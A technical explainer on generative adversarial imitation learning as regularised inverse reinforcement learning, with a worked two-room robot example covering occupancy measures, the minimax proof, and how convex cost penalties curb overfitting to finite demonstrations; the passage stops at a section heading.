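# Generative adversarial imitation learning as regularised inverse reinforcement learning, and whether convex penalties on the reward prevent overfitting

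## What problem do imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning solve?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which one agent, the learner, learns a task from recorded examples of another agent, the expert, doing it. The expert can be a human, such as a driver, or a program that already does the task well. Engineers use imitation learning when a task is easy to demonstrate but hard to specify. Most adults can drive, for example, but nobody has written down a formula that correctly scores every possible movement of a car. Two classical methods are behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train the learner to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. IRL first looks for a cost function under which the expert's behaviour is near-optimal, then trains the learner to keep that cost low.

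*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) starts from inverse reinforcement learning and derives the method now known as GAIL, which trains the learner against a classifier that distinguishes its behaviour from the expert's. The derivation puts a convex penalty on the cost because an unrestricted cost can fit a small set of recordings far too closely.

### States, policies and costs

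The usual model of a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution p₀ over starting states, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A cost c(s,a) attaches a number to each state-action pair. The reward is simply −c, so minimising cost and maximising reward are the same thing. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks the weight of later steps, and the expected discounted cost of a policy is

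E_π[c] = E[ c(s₀,a₀) + γ c(s₁,a₁) + γ² c(s₂,a₂) + … ].

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with low expected total cost when the cost is available. An imitation learner has to manage without the cost. In Ho and Ermon's setting, it has a fixed set of recorded expert trajectories and may practise in the environment, but it cannot ask the expert for more trajectories and receives no score.

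The running example is a cleaning robot that works in two rooms, a kitchen and a hall. At each step it either stays or switches rooms. It starts in the kitchen, its moves always succeed, and γ = 1/2. The expert stays with probability 5/8 when in the kitchen and with probability 1/2 when in the hall.

### Copying actions, and how errors compound

Behavioural cloning fits a policy to the recorded pairs (s,a) so that it predicts a from s. The training states come from the expert's trajectories, but the states the learner meets later come from its own. One wrong action can lead to a state the expert never visited, where the learner has no examples, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

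Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the episode's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) restate the bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If each step has a cost between 0 and 1, a policy with error probability ε on the expert's states has a total cost at most T²ε above the expert's over T steps. On some problems the excess does grow quadratically. A simple calculation illustrates the intuition in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020). The first mistake occurs at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and in the worst case the learner never recovers. With ε = 0.01, the learner then loses an average of about half a step in a 10-step episode and about 37 steps in a 100-step episode, so making the episode ten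 times longer increases the loss about seventyfold.

Ho and Ermon gave compounding error as a reason to prefer IRL, which learns a cost that ranks whole trajectories rather than single steps. This reason is weaker than it looked in 2016. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that cloning with the logarithmic loss, which rewards a policy for giving the recorded actions high probability, has an excess cost that grows only linearly with episode length. The result requires a deterministic expert that follows the same rule at every step, and a class of policies that contains the expert. Growth is quadratic again if the rule may change from step to step, and in general if the expert acts at random.

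### Inferring a cost, and why the problem is ill-posed

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), an early formal treatment of IRL, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. That set is always too large. For example, if the cost is the same number k for every state and action, every policy has expected cost k/(1−γ), so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. The problems with other costs are harder to see. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gleave and Toyer point out that some differences between candidate rewards, such as overall scale, never change the optimal policy, but others do, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached.

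The standard fix came in two steps. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the highest-entropy distribution over paths that matches the expert's average features, because it adds no assumptions beyond that match. From the GPS traces of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, they learned a cost for roads and turns based on 22 counts, such as miles of interstate or number of hard left turns. The lowest-cost route matched at least 90% of the driver's actual route on 53% of held-out trips, compared with 43% for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

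Their method assumed that the outcome of an action is certain, or nearly so. Where it is not, the entropy of a whole path includes the randomness of the environment, and maximising it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky results. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, therefore counted only the randomness of the actions, each conditioned on what the agent could have observed by then. With discounting, this causal entropy is

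H(π) = E_π[ −log π(a|s) ],

with the same discounted sum over time as before. The principle is still in use in much this form, for instance in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which applies it to very large populations of interacting agents.

With the entropy term in place, reinforcement learning for a cost c means minimising −H(π) + E_π[c]. (A weight λ on the entropy is often useful; here it is 1.) This problem has exactly one solution. Write Q(s,a) for the cost of taking action a in state s and continuing optimally, entropy included, and V(s) for the best value attainable from s. Then

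Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)],  V(s) = −log Σₐ exp(−Q(s,a)),  π(a|s) = exp(V(s) − Q(s,a)).

No other policy does as well as π. Any action probabilities p in state s have value Σₐ p(a)[Q(s,a) + log p(a)]. Substituting the formula for π turns this into V(s) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from π, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so only π attains the minimum, V(s). If there are two actions and their Q values differ by one unit, the action with the lower Q gets probability 0.73 and the other gets 0.27. If their Q values are equal, each gets 0.5. No action has probability zero, so an expert's occasional mistakes are now consistent with the model.

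Maximum causal entropy IRL then fits the cost. In Ho and Ermon's notation, with C the class of allowed costs and π_E the expert, the objective is

maximise over c in C: [ min over π of ( −H(π) + E_π[c] ) ] − E_π_E[c].

The first term is the lowest value any policy can achieve under c, and the second is the expert's expected cost. Since the minimum is taken over all policies, including the expert's, the expression cannot exceed −H(π_E), and it equals this bound exactly when the expert is the optimal policy for c. For the robot, the bound is −1.336. A constant cost now gives only −1.386, because its one optimal policy is to choose at random in both rooms, which the expert does not do. The cost c(s,a) = −log π_E(a|s) does reach the bound.

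*Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* rules out constant costs by replacing entropy with other strongly convex penalties on the policy. With any of these penalties, each cost determines a single policy, but many costs can lead to the same one. For example, adding u(s) − γE[u(s′)] to the cost, for any function u of the state, shifts both Q and V by u(s) and leaves the policy unchanged. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, describes all the rewards that lead to a given policy under entropy regularisation. It also shows that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. For someone who only wants a learner that behaves like the expert, the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment does not change.

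### Occupancy measures

Expected cost is an awkward function of the policy, because a change of action in one state alters how often the agent visits all the others. A change of variable removes the awkwardness. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π).

It sums to 1/(1−γ), so to 2 for the robot. Grouping the terms of the expected cost by pair, where before they stood in order of time, gives

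E_π[c] = Σₜ γᵗ Σ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) c(s,a) = Σ ρ_π(s,a) c(s,a),

where the unmarked sums run over all pairs. Expected cost is therefore linear in ρ.

Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. Visits to a state have to come from somewhere, either from the start or from an earlier step, and for every state s this gives one linear equation, the flow constraint:

Σₐ ρ(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′), summed over all earlier pairs (s′,a′).

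The robot's expert has occupancy 1.0 for staying in the kitchen, 0.6 for leaving it, and 0.2 each for staying in and leaving the hall. These values satisfy the constraint for the kitchen, where 1.0 + 0.6 = 1 + ½(1.0 + 0.2), and for the hall, where 0.2 + 0.2 = ½(0.6 + 0.2).

These constraints are also sufficient, as Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, proved: every non-negative ρ that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of some policy, namely

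π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σ ρ(s,a′), with the sum over actions a′.

Substituting this π into the flow constraints gives a square linear system that has only one solution when γ < 1. Both ρ and the occupancy measure of π solve it, so they are equal. Conversely, a policy with occupancy ρ must have these action probabilities, by the definition of ρ. In the kitchen, the ratio is 1.0/1.6 = 5/8, as it should be. The ratio is undefined (0/0) only in states the policy never reaches, where any action can be chosen because the choice affects neither cost nor occupancy.

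Policies and valid occupancy measures thus correspond one to one, but occupancy measures are much easier to work with. The valid measures form a convex set defined by linear constraints, expected cost is linear on that set, and Ho and Ermon show that causal entropy is strictly concave on it. These properties let them turn IRL into a min-max game between a cost function and a policy.

### What it means for a cost to overfit

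So far we have treated the expert's policy as known. In practice, we estimate E_π_E[c] by averaging over a finite set of recordings, which replaces the expert's occupancy measure with an empirical one that counts only the recorded states and actions. Suppose we have a single long recording of the robot's expert. The expert stays in the kitchen once, switches to the hall, comes straight back and then stays in the kitchen until the recording ends. If C contains every function of state and action, the objective leads to the costs in the last column below, which are unique only up to the shifts by u described above.

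| State and action | Expert's occupancy | Recorded occupancy | Cost fitted to the expert | Cost fitted to the recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, stay | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Kitchen, switch | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.25 |
| Hall, stay | 0.2 | 0 | 0.69 | rises without limit |
| Hall, switch | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0 |

The third row shows the overfitting. When the expert is in the hall, it stays there half the time, but it did not do so in the recording. Raising the cost of that state-action pair therefore leaves the recording's total cost unchanged and raises the total for any policy that uses the pair, so the objective keeps improving as the cost goes up. If the fitting stops when that cost is 100, the total is about 1 for the recording and about 21 for the expert's actual policy. A reward overfits, in this sense, when it separates the recorded demonstrations from everything else,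 including behaviour that the expert would also show. A learner trained on this reward will avoid staying in the hall only because the recording does not include it.

A few more recordings would fix this in a two-room world. Ho and Ermon had larger problems in mind, such as simulated bodies with continuous joint angles and speeds, and their recordings held about 50 state-action pairs each. In such spaces the expert almost never repeats a pair exactly, and nearly everything it might do is missing from the data. The taxi model was much less prone to this problem because its costs for types of road and turn applied across the whole city and could not single out the streets that some driver happened to take. However, it could only represent preferences about the 22 features it counted.

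Overfitting is also a different problem from the ambiguity of IRL. The ambiguity remains even when the expert's policy is known perfectly, and much of it does no harm to imitation. Overfitting comes from the gap between the expert's true occupancy measure and the one estimated from recordings. This gap changes what the learner does, but it shrinks as more recordings are collected.

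## How does inverse reinforcement learning become a game between a cost and a policy?

To deal with overfitting, Ho and Ermon allow every function of state and action as a cost but attach a penalty ψ(c) to each one. Their generalised problem is

maximise over all c: −ψ(c) + ( min over π of [ −H(π) + E_π[c] ] ) − E_π_E[c].

The penalty ψ, or reward regulariser, must be convex, which means that the penalty on the average of two costs never exceeds the average of their penalties. It must also be "closed" and "proper", which excludes functions that jump upward at a limit point or are infinite everywhere. It may be +∞ for some costs, which forbids them. The earlier problem with a limited class C is therefore the case in which ψ is zero inside C and +∞ outside, provided C is closed and convex.

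Read literally, this calls for two stages: find the best cost, then run reinforcement learning on it. Ho and Ermon proved that the two stages together give the same policy as a single minimisation,

minimise over π: −H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E),

where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure and ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ. No cost appears in this problem. The penalty now acts only through ψ*, which measures the mismatch between the learner's occupancy and the expert's.

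### The convex conjugate

For a list x of differences, one per state-action pair, the conjugate is

ψ*(x) = sup over c of [ Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) − ψ(c) ].

Take the penalty ψ(c) = ½ Σ c(s,a)² and a robot that chooses at random in both rooms. Its occupancy is 0.75 for each action in the kitchen and 0.25 for each in the hall. Subtracting the expert's 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 leaves differences of −0.25, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05. Each term xc − ½c² is largest at c = x, where it equals ½x², so

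ψ*(x) = ½ (0.0625 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 + 0.0025) = 0.045.

The cost that attains this value is the list of differences itself. It is positive for leaving the kitchen, which the random robot does too often, and negative for staying there, which it does too rarely.

Other penalties measure the same differences differently. If ψ is zero for costs between −1 and 1 and infinite for all others, the conjugate is the sum of absolute differences, 0.5. If ψ is zero for every cost, the cost can magnify any difference without limit, so the conjugate is infinite unless every difference is zero.

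Perfect matching (x = 0) does not always give the lowest value of ψ*. It does when ψ is smallest at a constant cost, because both occupancy measures sum to 1/(1−γ) and a constant cost therefore adds nothing to Σxc. But if the penalty is ½ Σ (c − c₀)², centred on a non-constant guess c₀, the conjugate becomes Σ x c₀ + ½ Σ x², and the learner gives up some resemblance to the expert in return for a lower cost under the guess.

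### Why the two problems have the same solution

The proof starts by replacing policies with occupancy measures. Expected cost is Σρc, and causal entropy becomes H(ρ) = −Σ ρ(s,a) log( ρ(s,a) / Σ ρ(s,a′) ), where the inner sum runs over actions a′. The whole objective is then one function,

L(ρ,c) = −H(ρ) − ψ(c) + Σ (ρ(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a)) c(s,a).

IRL and the single-stage problem differ only in the order of two operations. IRL minimises over ρ and then maximises over c. The single-stage problem maximises over c first, which gives −H(ρ) + ψ*(ρ − ρ_E) by the definition of the conjugate, and then minimises over ρ.

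The order in which players choose can affect the result of a game. Suppose two people each show one side of a coin, and the first wants the sides to match while the second wants them to differ. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The score is 0 if the first person must commit openly and 1 if the second must. If both may instead commit to probabilities, either order gives an expected score of ½. Convexity likewise makes the order irrelevant for L.

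As a function of ρ, L is strictly convex. This follows from the log-sum inequality, which holds for non-negative numbers:

(a₁ + a₂) log( (a₁ + a₂)/(b₁ + b₂) ) ≤ a₁ log(a₁/b₁) + a₂ log(a₂/b₂).

Suppose two occupancy measures are mixed, contributing a₁ and a₂ to one state-action pair and b₁ and b₂ to all visits to that state. The ratios a₁/b₁ and a₂/b₂ are then the two policies' action probabilities. Summing over all pairs shows that the mixture's entropy is at least the average entropy of its parts. It equals that average only if the policies agree, which means their occupancy measures are the same. The other terms of L are linear or constant in ρ. L is concave in c because −ψ is concave and the sum is linear.

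A minimax theorem now applies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the version Maurice Sion published in 1958. It requires two convex sets, at least one of them compact, and a function that is convex in the minimised variable and concave in the other, with mild continuity conditions. The set of valid occupancy measures is convex, and it is compact because it is closed and the non-negative entries of each measure have a fixed sum. The set of costs is convex but unbounded, which is allowed because only one set has to be compact. Both orders of minimisation and maximisation therefore give the same value, v.

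Let c̃ be a cost that solves the IRL problem and ρ_A an occupancy measure that solves the single-stage problem. Then

v = min over ρ of L(ρ, c̃) ≤ L(ρ_A, c̃) ≤ max over c of L(ρ_A, c) = v,

so every expression in the chain equals v. The pair (ρ_A, c̃) is a saddle point: neither a different policy nor a different cost would improve the result for the player who chooses it. In particular, ρ_A minimises L(ρ, c̃). Reinforcement learning on c̃ minimises the same function, because ψ(c̃) and Σρ_E c̃ do not depend on ρ. A strictly convex function has at most one minimiser, so the two routes lead to the same occupancy measure and hence to the same policy.

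The two routes may still differ in states that the policy never visits. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) explain in *Matching Multiple Experts* that this is harmless for a single agent but can matter with several, because one agent may change its behaviour and steer the others into states that the demonstrations never reached. The group can then suffer a loss proportional to 1/(1−γ), even if it matches the demonstrated occupancy perfectly. The conclusion is also weaker when the demonstrations contain no actions. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) adapts the argument to costs on pairs of successive states, but shows only that the two routes produce the same transition frequencies, which different policies may share.

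For the robot, with ψ(c) = ½ Σ c², the single-stage problem has the solution in the last row below.

| Policy | Probability of staying, kitchen | Probability of staying, hall | −H(π) | ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's | 0.625 | 0.500 | −1.336 | 0 | −1.336 |
| Random | 0.500 | 0.500 | −1.386 | 0.045 | −1.341 |
| Best trade-off | 0.560 | 0.494 | −1.375 | 0.013 | −1.362 |

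The corresponding cost is again the remaining difference in occupancy: −0.132 for staying in the kitchen, 0.081 for leaving it, and 0.023 and 0.029 for staying in and leaving the hall. Solving the equations for Q and V with these costs gives back the probabilities 0.560 and 0.494, and the IRL objective at this cost is also −1.362. The learner stops about halfway between random behaviour and the expert's because this penalty is strong compared with the entropy term. Dividing ψ by 100 multiplies its conjugate by 100, which brings the learner very close to the expert.

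### Without a penalty, costs are Lagrange multipliers

If ψ is constant, its conjugate is infinite except at a perfect match, so the learner must reproduce the expert's occupancy measure exactly. Ho and Ermon prove this case separately, and their proof also explains what the cost is. They consider the problem

minimise −H(ρ) over valid ρ, subject to ρ(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) for every pair.

The constraints in this problem leave only one candidate, so its value lies in the Lagrange multipliers, the numbers that convert constraints into terms of the objective. With a multiplier c(s,a) for each constraint, the Lagrangian is −H(ρ) + Σ c(ρ − ρ_E), which is L without a penalty. The dual problem is to minimise the Lagrangian over ρ and then maximise the result over the multipliers, which here is IRL. A recovered cost is thus a set of multipliers, one per state-action pair, under which an agent that is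 not constrained to match the expert still chooses to visit each pair exactly as often as the expert does.

These prices have an explicit form. The derivative of −H(ρ) with respect to ρ(s,a) is log π(a|s), as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculate. At the optimum, this derivative plus c(s,a) has to balance the multipliers u(s) of the flow constraints, which gives

c(s,a) = −log π_E(a|s) + u(s) − γ E[u(s′)].

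With u = 0, this is the cost fitted earlier to the robot's expert, and the terms in u are the same shifts as before. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* uses the same construction for large populations, but puts the multipliers on average features instead of single state-action pairs. It again uses Sion's theorem to show that the value is the same whether the minimum or the maximum is taken first.

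### From dual ascent to alternating updates

Dual ascent solves such a problem by improving the multipliers step by step, and Ho and Ermon point out that the older IRL algorithms work this way. Given a cost c, the algorithm first uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy π_c. The gradient of the unpenalised objective is then ρ_π_c − ρ_E, so the next step raises the cost of pairs that the learner visits more often than the expert and lowers the cost of the rest. If ψ is smooth, the algorithm also subtracts ψ's gradient. When the cost starts at zero, the robot acts at random, and the first gradient is the list −0.25, 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 from the conjugate example.

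Each step thus contains a complete reinforcement learning problem. Ziebart and colleagues solved this problem with a variant of value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every state. That works when the states can be enumerated. For a simulated body with many joints, solving the problem once may take as much computation as learning the task from a known reward, and the algorithm would have to solve it again after every change in the cost.

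The saddle point suggests a cheaper method. Since the goal is a pair (ρ,c) from which neither player wants to move, an algorithm can improve the policy a little against the current cost, then the cost a little against the current policy, and repeat. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition under which this succeeds. Each player's regret is the total amount by which its choices over K rounds fall short of the best single choice in hindsight. If the allowed costs form a convex set, the average of the K costs is within

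(regret of the cost player + regret of the policy player) / K

of the optimum. When both regrets grow like √K, the error shrinks like 1/√K, and reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

For bounded costs that are linear in fixed features, ordinary gradient steps, projected back into the allowed set, achieve this rate. The policy's regret is harder to keep low. Solving the reinforcement learning problem almost exactly in every round would do so, but it would bring back the inner loop. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite √K guarantees for purely incremental policy updates in two settings, finite-horizon problems with small tables of states and discounted problems with linear structure. These guarantees don't cover GAIL, which trains two neural networks in alternation. The theorem still gives the right target for GAIL, but whether training reaches it has to be tested empirically.

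### What the proof assumes

Some cost has to attain the maximum, which can fail to happen when ψ is constant. If the expert visits a state but never takes one of the available actions there, the formula above gives an infinite cost. No finite cost works, because the optimal policy with an entropy term gives every action a positive probability. The preprint claimed exact matching without any condition on the expert. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, called the proof "quite sloppy" and asked for Slater's condition, a standard requirement for a problem and its dual to have equal values. In the conference version, Ho and Ermon require the expert's occupancy to be positive for every state-action pair, and elsewhere assume that the IRL problem has a solution.

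A deterministic expert violates the positivity condition whenever it has a choice of actions. This matters little if the expert's policy is known. Costs can then approach the optimum without reaching it, but the policies they induce still approach the expert's. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove, for finite-horizon problems, that the shortfall in the objective is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's distribution over trajectories and the learner's. Adding a penalty such as ½ Σ c² ensures that some finite cost reaches the maximum, because the rest of the objective never exceeds −H(π_E) and the penalty on very large costs outweighs any gain from them.

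Uniqueness depends on the entropy term. If its weight λ is zero and the penalty is ½ Σ c², the single-stage problem still has the expert's occupancy as its only solution. But because the learner's occupancy then matches the expert's, the recovered cost is zero everywhere, and reinforcement learning on a zero cost may return any policy at all. The game therefore still produces the right learner, but the recovered cost would be useless for training a policy in a second stage. A zero entropy weight does occur in practice, since Ho and Ermon used it in eight of their nine control tasks.

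The proof also assumes finite sets of states and actions, although some of those nine tasks were continuous. In continuous spaces, the occupancy measures and the costs both form infinite-dimensional sets, and compactness is no longer automatic. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have since extended much of the theory to general state and action spaces with a finite horizon and bounded rewards. In that setting, min-max IRL is still convex in the reward, and a compact convex class of rewards guarantees a saddle point. That guarantee does not cover the class of all functions, which Ho and Ermon wanted to allow.

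The same work shows that the min-max form has an advantage over maximum likelihood, which chooses the reward whose optimal policy makes the recorded actions most probable. The two methods are equivalent when transitions are deterministic, even on a finite set of recordings. But when transitions are random, the min-max problem remains convex, while the likelihood problem in general does not.

The penalty ψ must be convex as a function of the cost itself. Ho and Ermon considered this a weak requirement, because it places no condition on how a program represents the cost. But a penalty that is convex in the weights of a neural network may not be convex in the cost. Consider a network whose output is the product of three weights, c = w₁w₂w₃, with the common penalty ½(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²). The smallest penalty that can produce the output c is 1.5 |c|^(2/3), which is 0 for c = 0 and 6 for c = 8. Convexity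 would require it to be at most 3, the average of those two values, for c = 4, but it is about 3.8. The set of costs that a fixed network can represent need not be convex either, nor need the set of occupancy measures that a policy network can produce. Without convexity, the two orders of play may give different values, as with the coins, and the policy trained on the best cost need not be the policy that wins the game.

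Finally, ψ must not depend on the learner's policy, though it may depend on the expert's data, which stay fixed. Suppose the penalty is Σ ρ(s,a) c(s,a)², weighted by the learner's own visits, as in some later methods. L is still convex in ρ and concave in c, so the minimax theorem still applies. But the last step of the proof fails, because the penalty no longer drops out when the cost is fixed. The learner at the saddle point is optimal for the cost c − c², and ordinary reinforcement learning on c will generally produce a different policy.

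### Regularising the policy is a different operation

The phrase "regularised IRL" often refers to something else. In *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the convex function is Ω, which applies to the action probabilities in each state and takes the place of −H. Written with costs, the problem is

maximise over c: ( min over π of [ Ω(π) + E_π[c] ] ) − ( Ω(π_E) + E_π_E[c] ).

There is no penalty on the cost c. The paper gives an explicit solution for each differentiable Ω. With that solution as the cost, the learner's objective becomes a discounted sum of Bregman divergences between its action probabilities and the expert's. A Bregman divergence measures how far a convex function lies above its tangent, and for negative entropy it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For any choice of Ω, the sum is zero only when the learner copies the expert.

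Changing Ω therefore changes the recovered cost but not the final policy. With entropy as Ω, the costs recovered from the robot's expert are 0.47 for staying in the kitchen and 0.98 for leaving, a gap of 0.51. With half the sum of squared probabilities as Ω, the same formula gives −0.36 and −0.11, a gap of 0.25. Each cost, used with its own regulariser, produces a learner that stays with probability 5/8. Changing ψ does alter the policy, as the table showed, where a learner with the same entropy term stayed with probability 0.560.

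The choice of Ω also determines which experts a finite cost can explain. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with a single state and two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. Under entropy regularisation the optimal probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88, while half the squared norm gives 0 and 1. With the second regulariser, a finite cost can therefore explain an expert that never takes one of the actions. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warned that a strictly convex Ω might not be strictly convex in the occupancy measure, which the uniqueness step of the proof requires. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour later proved that it always is.

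The two kinds of regulariser can therefore appear in the same problem, and *A Generalised Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2021) includes both in one saddle-point proof. Ω replaces the entropy term in the single-stage objective, and ψ* still measures the mismatch. If ψ is constant, then for any choice of Ω the policy's occupancy measure must exactly match the one used for the expert, even if that one was estimated from only a few recordings.

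## Why does an unrestricted reward overfit, and what does a convex penalty change?

When ψ is constant, the learner must reproduce the expert's occupancy measure exactly. With the empirical occupancy measure ρ̂ in its place, the learner's problem becomes

minimise over π: −H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ̂).

A constant ψ then requires the learner to copy the accidents of the recordings as well.

### Unrecorded actions become forbidden

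Suppose first that some policy has exactly the occupancy measure ρ̂. The learner must then adopt that policy and can never visit a state-action pair missing from the recordings. Ho and Ermon gave this as a reason for rejecting a constant ψ. In a large environment most entries of ρ̂ are zero, so exact matching prevents the learner from doing most of what the expert might do, "simply due to lack of data".

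Overfitting affects rare actions most. If the expert takes an action one time in ten, the probability that it appears in none of four independent demonstrations is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If actions are continuous, such as the torque on a joint, matching ρ̂ means replaying the recorded values.

Statisticians had met the same problem in density estimation. *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization* (Dudík, Phillips and Schapire, 2007) estimated where bird species live from lists of sightings, often a hundred or fewer per species. The basic method picks the highest-entropy distribution whose feature averages equal those of the sample. Some features recorded only whether a variable such as temperature exceeded a threshold. With every threshold allowed, the constraints confined the estimated distribution to the exact values found at the sightings.

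They also noted that sample averages almost never equal the true averages, so the true distribution violates the constraints. Similarly, the behaviour of the cleaning robot's expert violates the constraints set by the single recording of it.

### When no policy fits the recordings

Often no policy has the occupancy measure ρ̂. Suppose the kitchen door now sticks, so that an attempt to leave the kitchen succeeds only half the time, and the rest of the robot's world is unchanged. In one recording, the expert gets out on the first attempt, comes straight back and then stays in the kitchen. The recorded occupancy is 1 for trying to leave the kitchen, 0.5 for leaving the hall, 0.5 for staying in the kitchen and 0 for staying in the hall.

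These numbers violate the flow constraint for the hall. One unit of attempts to leave the kitchen should produce ½ × ½ = 0.25 units of visits to the hall, but the recording has 0.5. The door opened for the expert more often than it does on average, so no policy can match these numbers in expectation.

An unpenalised cost can exploit this luck without limit. Choose a number k and set the costs as follows.

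| State and action | Cost | Recorded occupancy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, stay | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Kitchen, try to leave | k/4 | 1 | k/4 |
| Hall, stay | −k/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall, leave | −k | 0.5 | −k/2 |

The recording has a total cost of −k/4. Every policy has an expected cost of exactly 0, because these costs have the form u(s) − γE[u(s′)], where u is −k in the hall and 0 in the kitchen, where the robot starts. The IRL objective is higher when the recording has a lower cost than every policy, so these costs raise it by k/4. Since k can be as large as we like, the objective has no maximum and the IRL problem has no solution.

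This failure is worse than a single infinite cost. Adding a cost of the form u(s) − γE[u(s′)] to any other cost never changes which policy is optimal, but it can raise the objective as far as we want. An algorithm that only maximises the objective can therefore reach arbitrarily high values while almost any policy is optimal for its current cost, so the objective no longer distinguishes between policies.

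The same thing happens whenever ρ̂ lies outside the set of valid occupancy measures. Because that set is convex and closed, some cost function gives the recordings a lower cost than every policy, by at least a fixed positive margin. Multiplying the cost function by k multiplies the margin by k, and the entropy term can't offset this because it is bounded. Random transitions can put ρ̂ outside the set, and so can recordings that stop early. If a recording of the robot ends after ten steps, its occupancies sum to 1.998 instead of 2, so even a constant cost k > 0 gives the recording a total of 1.998k and every policy a total of 2k.

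### Without restrictions, IRL can become behavioural cloning

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2026 an identity that explains both failures. They work with a finite horizon; with discounting, the same calculation gives, for a recording that starts in s₀,

V(s₀) − Σ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ) = Σ γᵗ log π_c(aₜ|sₜ) + Σ γᵗ⁺¹ ( E[V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(sₜ₊₁) ),

where π_c is the optimal policy for the cost c, V is its value function, and the expectation is over the next state given sₜ and aₜ. To derive it, take the logarithm of π = exp(V − Q), substitute the formula for Q, and add up the terms along the recording.

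The left side is the unpenalised IRL objective for one recording. The first sum on the right is the log-likelihood of the recorded actions, with later steps counting less. The second sum measures luck. It is positive when the recording moved into lower-cost states than its actions would produce on average. For the sticky door, the costs in the table add exactly k/4 to the second sum and nothing to the log-likelihood.

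The luck terms average to zero over the expert's true distribution, so min-max IRL is equivalent to maximum likelihood over the policies that the allowed costs induce. On a finite set of recordings, the luck terms are zero if the starting state and all transitions are deterministic, because each next state then equals its expectation. A random starting state alone matters little, since one can use the recorded distribution of starting states instead of the true one.

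Four years earlier, *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) gave a related result. It shows that for rewards linear in fixed features, maximum likelihood is the Lagrangian dual of maximum-entropy IRL, and concludes that any stationary point is a global optimum. A small example by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour shows that this result can fail on finite data when transitions are random. The example is a two-step task whose reward has two parameters, with a single recording that includes one random transition. The negative log-likelihood is 1.29 at the parameters (2, 4) and 1.48 at (−4, 2), but 1.64 halfway between them, where a convex function could not exceed 1.48.

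The equivalence implies that every policy that gives each action a positive probability is optimal for some cost, namely −log π(a|s). If IRL allows all costs, it therefore searches over all such policies, and the likelihood is highest when the learner copies the action frequencies recorded in each state, which is behavioural cloning with a lookup table. For example, the costs fitted earlier to the robot's single recording, 0.34, 1.25 and 0, are the negative logarithms of the recorded frequencies 5/7, 2/7 and 1. The cost that rose without limit corresponds to a frequency of zero.

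Ho and Ermon preferred IRL to cloning because a cost ranks whole trajectories. This advantage disappears when transitions are deterministic and the cost is unrestricted. The two methods then choose the same actions in recorded states, and the recordings do not determine their actions in other states. Random transitions alone do not restore the advantage. For example, if the allowed costs are exactly −log π for the policies π in some class, then V is zero in every state, the luck terms vanish, and IRL matches cloning over that class on any set of recordings.

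On finite data, IRL thus differs from cloning mainly in the restriction or penalty on the cost. Leaving computation aside, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recommend IRL when a reward with few parameters explains the expert but the policy is hard to write down directly. They recommend cloning when the policy has the simpler description and no allowed reward induces it. The taxi model has 22 features, so it suits IRL.

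### A penalty on the cost is a tolerance on the match

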